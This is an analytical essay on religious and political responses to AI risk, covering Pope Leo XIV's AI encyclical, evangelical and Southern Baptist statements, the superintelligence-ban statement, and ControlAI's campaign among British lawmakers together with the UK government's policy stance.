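Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical at the Vatican on 25 May 2026, and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of the speakers. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), from the US bishops' conference (USCCB), reports that the Vatican had been talking with technology companies for nearly a decade. Leo said that AI "needs to be disarmed". The Catholic Weekly's *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* reports that he had heard about weapons almost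 beyond human control, and about algorithms that used prejudiced data to deny people healthcare and jobs. He compared AI with nuclear energy, which he said must also serve the common good. The comparison suggests that he wants governments to control how people use AI rather than abolish it.

In the encyclical, Leo called for robust regulation and a slowdown (Winfield, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*). Shortly before the launch, he said that investment in AI and advanced weapons was leading the world into a "spiral of annihilation" (Winfield and Santalucia, 2026, *Pope Leo warns of ‘spiral of annihilation’*). In August, he warned that AI could become a tool of "economic colonialism" (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI’s new ‘form of domination’*).

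Leo has also warned about relationships, describing the challenge in a January message as "protecting human identity and authentic relationships" (AFP's *Pope warns against risks of AI algorithms*, 2026). This concern applies directly to chatbots sold as companions. He had already turned down a proposal for an AI version of himself, according to USCCB's *Pope nixes 'virtual pope' idea, explains concerns about AI* (2025).

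Legislators would still have to turn these principles into rules. A state could protect people from biased algorithms by requiring companies to test their software, or by letting anyone the software rejects appeal to a human. Testing could catch a bias that affects thousands of applicants, while an appeal helps one person the software judged wrongly. Belief in human dignity supports both measures but doesn't show which is worth the cost.

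### Reception in American politics

The Jesuits of Canada and the United States wrote to congressional leaders on 2 June, days after the encyclical's release, about what it meant for AI policy (Desciak, 2026, *Jesuits to Congress*). Catholic policy experts thought it was already shaping discussions in Congress and could help produce rules on children's online safety and worker protection (Flores, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*). However, people who lobby for the Church's positions have some reason to see influence, and the encyclical's supporters could not cite any new federal law as evidence of it. By late August, Bill Gates and a congressman from Silicon Valley had also endorsed the encyclical (McLellan, 2026, *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*).

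On 28 September a journalist asked Pope Leo XIV whether AI might wipe out humanity. The Tablet's *Aboard Papal Plane From France, Pope Leo XIV Speaks on AI* (2026) reports that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night, but thought the experts' concerns were serious and not "fake news". He said a Vatican commission was looking for ways to keep AI from becoming able to destroy humanity. President Trump, by contrast, has called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax".

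The next day Trump announced that technology executives had agreed to voluntary safety standards, including independent audits. It is very unlikely that he arranged this in response to a remark made the evening before. *Trump pushes ahead on AI in face of ongoing concerns* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that he also told *Time* he would not "kill a thing based on phony threats". It cites an AP-NORC poll in which 31 per cent of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, but the poll doesn't show whether the pope influenced their views.

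Leo wants political leaders and AI companies to meet to discuss the danger. American voters are less united on international cooperation than on safeguards. Balara reports that in the May Fox poll, 51 per cent wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 per cent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans opposed it.

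### Southern Baptists and other evangelicals

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, took up AI well before Leo became pope. Its Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission published a statement of principles in 2019 with more than 70 signatories. In 2023, delegates to its annual meeting passed a resolution asking for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI.

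The main argument of the Southern Baptist resolution, quoted in Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* (2023), is that being human depends on "divinely granted ontological status", meaning what God made people to be, rather than on "human capabilities". If worth depended on intelligence, a cleverer machine would be worth more than a person, and a person with a severe intellectual disability would be worth less than her neighbours. A resolution on disability in *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026) applies the same belief, describing human worth as "undiminished by physical, intellectual, or developmental differences".

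In June 2026 Southern Baptist leaders issued the Brentwood Statement, mainly to guide pastors and churches. The Brentwood Statement urges Christians to resist "efficiency and convenience at any cost" (Lifeway, 2026).

A different group of evangelicals had written to Trump in May 2025. The main signatories, the Reverends Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, were Trump's political allies. According to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, Moore had served on the evangelical board of Trump's first campaign and Rodriguez had spoken at his first inauguration. The full letter is in *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk group that campaigns against extreme risks from technology.

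Few religious texts on AI favour development as strongly as this one. The signatories wanted the AI revolution to move faster, though responsibly, and wrote "We must win" about the race with other countries. They wanted tools that cure diseases, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They also wanted Trump to convene an advisory council that included ethicists and people of faith.

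The letter assumes that America can win the AI race with tools alone. If a rival built a smarter autonomous system, Trump might feel he had to build one too, and the letter doesn't address what he should do then. The signatories could reply that a country hasn't won anything by building a machine nobody can control. That is persuasive if the machine is uncontrollable, but a government in a race may convince itself that it can control its own.

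Evangelicals also joined the alliance against federal override of state AI laws. In June 2025 Logos & Sofia (2025), a coalition of faith leaders, wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the proposed ban on such laws. The National Association of Evangelicals supported the letter and argued that both federal and state governments had a duty to protect people from abuse. When the ban reappeared in the defence bill that November, the association's president, Walter Kim, and other evangelicals objected again, this time with more than a dozen rabbis. They wanted to protect children from predatory online services and workers from opaque software. They would accept a strong federal law if it left states free to act, much as Representative Trahan proposed a year later.

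### An argument without a forecast

Unlike the extinction argument, which depends on a forecast, the argument from dignity starts from the premise that people have equal worth and therefore owe each other honesty, care and fair treatment. Some uses of AI already violate those duties, or replace a person who could fulfil them with a machine that can't. On this view, governments should limit those uses.

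If a chatbot tells a lonely fourteen-year-old that it loves her, her pastor can object that it is imitating a friend who would owe her loyalty and the truth. His objection doesn't depend on whether more powerful models are coming, so it would be just as strong if AI progress stopped tomorrow. The argument that AI could cause human extinction would lose most of its force in that case.

However, dignity provides no way to measure how much precaution is enough, whereas supporters of the extinction argument can at least roughly estimate what a safety law is worth. Dignity can also support both sides of a dispute. For example, software that detects cancer serves the sick in a town with no doctor, even though it replaces a meeting between two people. Kim himself praises AI's potential to relieve suffering.

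In October 2025 Christian and Jewish leaders met in Rome and signed a statement on AI that gave both religious and secular grounds for human worth. They wrote that a Creator formed people in his image, and they also appealed to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. An atheist who rejects the idea that God gave humans their worth can still accept the Universal Declaration and most of the signatories' requests. They wanted AI to be accurate and transparent, to protect privacy and security, and to serve human dignity and the common good. They also asked for independent evaluation and safeguards for children.

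Religious leaders sometimes cite forecasts. The evangelicals who wrote to Trump quoted Bill Gates's prediction of mass unemployment and Sam Altman's remark that AI might end the world. Combining religious arguments with forecasts might reach people who find extinction too remote, but the experiment by Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test this, since none of its 18 messages had a religious theme.

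### The statement on superintelligence

A statement that the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025 brought together the two kinds of argument. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the papal adviser Paolo Benanti among the signatories, along with Moore and Kim. Many signatories came from rival camps, and Transformer headlined its report *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The Future of Life Institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures.

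The institute released the statement with a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Its president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95 per cent "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to come from a different result, that only 5 per cent supported the present unregulated development. But someone who opposes unregulated development might want only a few rules on chatbots, and could still want America to build superintelligence first.

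The Rome leaders signed their statement the next day. They called for a "red line" with almost the same conditions, which would bar superintelligence until people agree that it is safe, controllable and wanted. Moore and Kim signed both texts, so the two statements are not independent expressions of religious opinion.

The Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk group, has helped to organise religious opinion. It hosts the letter to Trump and supports a programme that gives pastors, imams and religious teachers practical tools for dealing with AI's risks, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025). The Southern Baptists had published their principles six years earlier, so the Future of Life Institute did not create religious interest in AI, but it may have steered some of that interest towards superintelligence.

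### Where the allies part

The statement was easy to share partly because it is so short. Harder cases separate people who fear extinction from people who argue from dignity:

| Case | Extinction argument alone | Religious argument from dignity |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot poses as a child's friend | No objection | Objection |
| A company builds a system nobody can control | Objection | Objection |
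| A safe superintelligence does all the work | No objection | Many would object |
| A machine appears to be conscious | No answer | Southern Baptists would probably deny it human status |

The prohibition would end if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and most people wanted it. Moore, however, called building such machines "immoral" as well as dangerous, and a scientific consensus on safety would answer only the second objection. Some technologists see a world where nobody needs to work as the reward for getting AI right, but in the letter to Trump, the signatories warn against such a world and attribute that warning to virtually all religious traditions.

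Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome people's biological limits, for example by ending ageing or merging minds with machines. In *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*, the Catholic ethicist Camosy (2026) accepts that some people in the industry hold this view but argues that many at AI companies share the Church's vision. If he is right, religious leaders may find allies inside the companies they want to regulate.

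Some researchers think a conscious machine could deserve moral consideration. The 2023 Southern Baptist resolution leaves little room for this view, because it states that only God can create life and that abilities don't make something human. A law against mistreating AI systems could therefore divide people who had campaigned together for safety tests.

Southern Baptists also hold positions on sex and gender that many secular allies reject. In 2025 their messengers (delegates) opposed same-sex marriage and laws that recognise transgender identity, according to Christianity Today (2025). Both sides could support a ban on sexual chatbots for children, but they would probably split over a clause to stop chatbots from discussing gender identity with teenagers.

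Religious leaders disagree about how fast AI should develop. Pope Leo wants it to slow down, while the evangelicals who wrote to Trump want it to accelerate. A coalition could avoid that dispute in a bill on children's chatbots, but not in a bill to pause AI development.

### Leaders and members

A church leader's signature doesn't show what the congregation thinks. Southern Baptist resolutions are not binding. A former head of the ERLC, writing for The Christian Post (2023), calls them a serious indicator of consensus and says that messengers passed the AI resolution overwhelmingly. But messengers care enough about church affairs to attend a national meeting, and many members don't. The letter to Trump is even weaker evidence. It is written in the name of "Christian leaders of the USA" and lists about thirty signatories. They include the head of the Assemblies of God, but also a retired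 Church of England vicar.

The polls suggest that Catholics don't share all of the pope's worries about AI. Balara reports that in April 2026, 52 per cent of Catholic voters had a favourable view of AI, compared with 43 per cent of all voters. If Catholics made up a fifth of the sample, about 200 people, their margin of error was at least 7 points. Other voters would then have averaged about 41 per cent, and chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large. But the report highlighted the groups with the most favourable views, and selecting groups this way tends to exaggerate differences.

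Religion may not explain the gap either. Republicans (53 per cent) and people in households earning $100,000 or more (54 per cent) were about as favourable as Catholics, and many Catholics belong to one or both groups. A person can also like AI and want strict rules for it.

Protestant churchgoers seem more worried, although they answered a different question. The Baptist Paper reported that about 61 per cent were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, 28 per cent were not and 11 per cent were unsure. Someone who dislikes AI-written sermons could say they were concerned without wanting Congress to regulate AI.

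Fox interviewed the Catholic voters in its poll a month before the encyclical, so their answers can't show whether Leo changed any minds. Repeating the question would help, but with 200 Catholics in each poll, the margin of error on the change would be about 10 points. A pollster would need several times as many to detect a modest effect. There is little reason to expect a large one, since American Catholics still divide by party on climate change after Pope Francis devoted an encyclical to it in 2015.

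Local clergy may have more influence than a pope or a convention, because their congregations know them and can ask questions. The organisers of the programme for pastors and imams could test this by choosing at random which congregations take part first, then asking members of all the congregations whether they have contacted a legislator about AI.

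## Britain: persuading legislators and persuading voters

ControlAI, a campaign group in the AI-risk community that wants governments to ban superintelligence, has argued directly to British lawmakers since late 2024 that AI could cause human extinction. By May 2026, 125 of them had signed its statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, but Britain still has no law on advanced AI. The signatories include two bishops who sit in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament.

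### How the briefings worked

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began. About three of its staff handled its outreach to British lawmakers, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post by lgonza on the Effective Altruism Forum. They emailed lawmakers they had never met, followed up when they got no reply, and offered a 45-minute briefing. lgonza belongs to a community that some ControlAI staff founded, and many of the post's figures come from ControlAI.

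Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser who gave many of the briefings, estimates in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80 to 85 per cent of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, so few offices had anyone free to study AI.

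García Martínez first showed lawmakers the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, whose signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She did not open by saying herself that AI might kill everyone, because lawmakers had no reason to believe a stranger from a campaign group. Once a lawmaker wanted to know why the signatories were worried, she explained that developers train AI systems on data instead of programming them line by line, and so don't fully understand how they work. She then compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies must show to be safe before the public uses them.

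Some lawmakers objected that executives exaggerate AI's power to attract investors. She replied that Hinton had left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. The comparison with aircraft is easier to attack, because regulators know how to test a plane from engineers' study of decades of crashes, and nobody has a similar test for superintelligence. ControlAI would say the lack of a test is a reason not to build superintelligence.

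### What the signatories agreed to

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* begins by noting that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI executives have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. It then praises specialised AI, such as systems for medicine, and warns that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security". It ends by asking Britain to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

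Signing did not commit anyone to a particular bill or to a ban. A lawmaker could also sign without believing that AI might cause extinction, because the statement only reports that eminent people have said so. Still, García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that staff and MPs who saw an early version predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but some lawmakers did.

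The signatories don't all want the same thing. Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP who leads the effort in the Lords, told Ahmed that success would mean both guardrails on superintelligence and serious investment in British AI (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026). Other supporters may think the country needs less AI development, but both groups can sign the statement.

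Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, divided almost equally between the Lords and the elected House of Commons. The other 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which have little say over AI law. ControlAI calls its support cross-party but does not publish totals by party. Its list names 44 MPs, and matching them to the parties they stood for in 2024 gives these figures:

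| Party | MPs elected in 2024 | On ControlAI's list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 411 | 25 | 6% |
| Conservative | 121 | 3 | 2% |
| Liberal Democrat | 72 | 1 | 1% |
| Scottish National Party | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| Green | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Plaid Cymru (Welsh nationalist) | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| SDLP and Alliance (Northern Ireland) | 3 | 2 | 67% |

The campaign has support from left and right, but it is strongest in small parties that have no chance of forming a government. Conservatives are better represented among the supporting peers, who include Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister. Labour's share would be a little higher if the count excluded its ministers, who can't publicly demand a law that the government hasn't agreed to. García Martínez noticed few differences between parties in her meetings, so the gaps may reflect legislators' freedom to sign more than their views on the argument.

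### Why extinction worked better in Parliament

In message experiments, including the Social Change Lab trial in Britain, messages about extinction shifted public opinion less than messages about any everyday harm. Yet about one in three of the lawmakers whom ControlAI briefed had signed by May 2025, and the rate later rose to about 48.5 per cent.

The two results are compatible. People in the experiments read a short text, while legislators had 45 minutes and could ask questions. Preparing for rare disasters is also part of legislators' job, and they can sign a statement at once. ControlAI needed only a small minority to agree, whereas a mass campaign needs a message that persuades nearly everyone.

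The success rate overstates what the briefings achieved, because lawmakers who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the argument than those who ignored the emails. The briefings also can't account for all the signatures. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings. If 48.5 per cent of them led to a signature, that accounts for about 78, and the other 47 people signed for other reasons, some after hearing from constituents or colleagues. García Martínez says that after the first 40 or 50 lawmakers signed, supporters began introducing new ones and each signature took less work.

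### A march and two surveys

On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026), which organised the march with Pull the Plug and others, called it the largest protest ever specifically about AI. The marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* found that the call had reached well beyond people who follow AI policy, since the people its reporter asked had not heard about the week's main AI dispute.

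The march drew 300 people, fewer than one for each of Britain's 650 constituencies, so few MPs can have felt any pressure from it. *One year of PauseAI UK* discusses a hopeful scenario in which protests double in size every seven months until a million people march on Westminster. Starting from 300, that would take almost seven years.

Many more people support regulation in polls. In a survey of more than 3,500 people, published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72 per cent said laws would make them more comfortable with AI. In a YouGov poll commissioned by ControlAI, 79 per cent supported creating a British AI regulator and 87 per cent supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release.

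The YouGov questions, as García Martínez reports them, mention no cost, a weakness they share with most American polls on AI rules. The institutes' question measures whether laws would reassure people, not whether they want Parliament to spend time on them. The answers still matter to ministers, who want businesses and public services to use more AI. If people are uneasy partly because there are no rules, a safety law could help.

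### The promised bill and its substitutes

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The party won a large majority but had not introduced such a bill by December 2026. According to Hansard, the official record, when an MP asked in the Commons, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?", the minister replied that 75 per cent of a separate plan for AI growth was complete.

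ControlAI's supporters have meanwhile used the opportunities open to members outside the government. In January 2026 they led two debates in the Lords. Lord Fairfax warned in one that there might be only about five years to act (Parallel Parliament (2026) reprints the speech), and Lord Hunt asked in the other about an international moratorium. Proposals for new laws followed:

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Main demand |
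|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Amendment to a cyber-security bill | Let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency |
| 8 September | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Ban building or running superintelligence in Britain |
| 14 September | Report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights | Pass an AI law and create one independent watchdog that can punish companies |
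| 18 November | Report by the Commons business committee | Fill ten gaps, including access to models, incident reports and a power to halt deployment |

The Labour MP Alex Sobel was involved in the first three. He drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help, then introduced the September bill, which ControlAI wrote, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. He also chairs the human rights committee, but its report is the work of a cross-party group and covers more than his bill does. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a watchdog that would handle complaints about AI and oversee the whole supply chain.

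The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) is better evidence that concern has spread beyond the campaign, because only one of the committee's 11 members, Chris Bloore, appears on ControlAI's list. The report points out that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, depends on companies' goodwill. The institute can't compel a developer to hand over a model before release or to disclose an incident.

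Sobel's allies also wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that summer. More than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, asked him to back the ban and seek a treaty, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Fewer people signed this letter than the milder statement, which had 93 signatories at Westminster by May. Some supporters of regulation may have thought a ban went too far, and others may not have seen the letter in time.

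The government rejected the ban but was exploring targeted measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). A week later, a spokesperson said ministers should not assume that existing rules would always be enough (*UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, Business Quarter, 2026).

### Burnham puts international principles first

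On 30 November Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other Commons committees. He read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute said that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to control them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the four principles he proposed:

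- People can control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles. At home he announced a Cabinet committee on AI and promised to pass the cyber-security bill, but he did not announce an AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that an international agreement would come before any dedicated British AI law.

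On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, explained why the government was reluctant to require independent testing of frontier AI. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that American and Chinese companies build the most advanced models, so Britain could lose access to them if it passed such a law.

That is a serious objection to requiring a long test before release, since a developer could respond by launching in Britain last. The objection to requiring incident reports is weaker, because California already requires them from the same companies. Google DeepMind also has its headquarters in London and could not easily avoid British law. An international agreement would cover more of the industry, but the G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could weaken or block it.

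ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office, and Burnham's principle that "humans must always retain control" is close to its message. But in the transcript published by the business committee's chair (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*), he gave other reasons for speaking out: the institute's letter, conversations with AI companies and a sharp rise in AI-assisted cyber-attacks during November. The campaign may have made MPs more willing to listen, but there is little evidence that it changed the prime minister's mind.

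### Why support has not produced a law

In Britain the government decides what the Commons debates on most days. Bills from backbenchers, the MPs who hold no government or opposition post, get 13 Fridays in a normal session, and other bills have priority over ones like Sobel's for that time. If time runs out, a single MP can stop such a bill by shouting "object". Most of the people ControlAI has persuaded therefore have no power to schedule a law, although they can speak about it.

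AI companies concentrate on ministers. lgonza counted 314 ministerial meetings about AI at the science and technology department between October 2024 and the end of 2025, in which industry outnumbered other groups by 8.7 to 1. Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings, all the non-industry groups together had 28, and ControlAI had none. Meeting companies is part of a technology minister's job, and the count can't show whether any meeting changed a decision. But it suggests that ministers hear the case for light rules far more often than the case against them.

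AI is a low priority for voters, so ministers lose little by waiting. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent lawmakers just over 10,000 emails, or about 15 for each MP. In the Big Ask, a climate campaign that Friends of the Earth launched in 2005, around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, or about 300 for each MP. Sixty-four per cent of MPs signed a motion supporting that campaign, while about 7 per cent are on ControlAI's list. The government included a climate bill in its programme 18 months after the Big Ask began.

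lgonza uses the same comparison to argue that ControlAI recruits unusually fast for its size, which is true. Signing a parliamentary motion also takes less commitment than signing ControlAI's statement. But the Big Ask got its law after constituents had written to MPs in large numbers, and ControlAI has nothing similar yet. MPs' signatures alone may not be enough. Zero Hour, a more recent climate campaign, has won the support of 192 MPs, and in January 2025 the Commons adjourned the debate on its bill without passing it.

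The timetable lets ministers ignore a popular proposal, and low salience lets them do so without much political damage, but neither explains why they would want to. Lobbying may be part of the reason, but a government that depends on foreign models and wants economic growth could have reached Reynolds's view without it.

### Differences from the United States

British law limits what parties, candidates and outside groups may spend on an election campaign, and bans paid political advertising on television and radio. Nobody could legally spend against Sobel on the scale that Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores, although Sobel's bill is far stricter than the RAISE Act. The limits probably made it easier for MPs to sign, but they also prevent a British version of Public First from spending millions to reward those who did.

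Party discipline is also stronger in Britain than in the United States. An American legislator can write a bill, find allies in both parties and defy the leadership. A British MP who votes against the government on an important bill can lose her place in the parliamentary party, and with it her chance of standing for that party again.

Residents also have fewer chances to vote on AI's local effects. Councils decide whether developers may build data centres, and ministers can take over the largest cases. Residents can object to an application but can seldom force a binding referendum on it, so opponents have little chance to win the kind of votes that American towns held in November.

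A British prime minister could pass an AI law much more easily than an American president could. With a Commons majority and loyal MPs, Burnham could get a bill through in months, because the Lords can delay most government bills but can't block them for good. An American president would usually need votes from the other party as well, because of the Senate's 60-vote rule.
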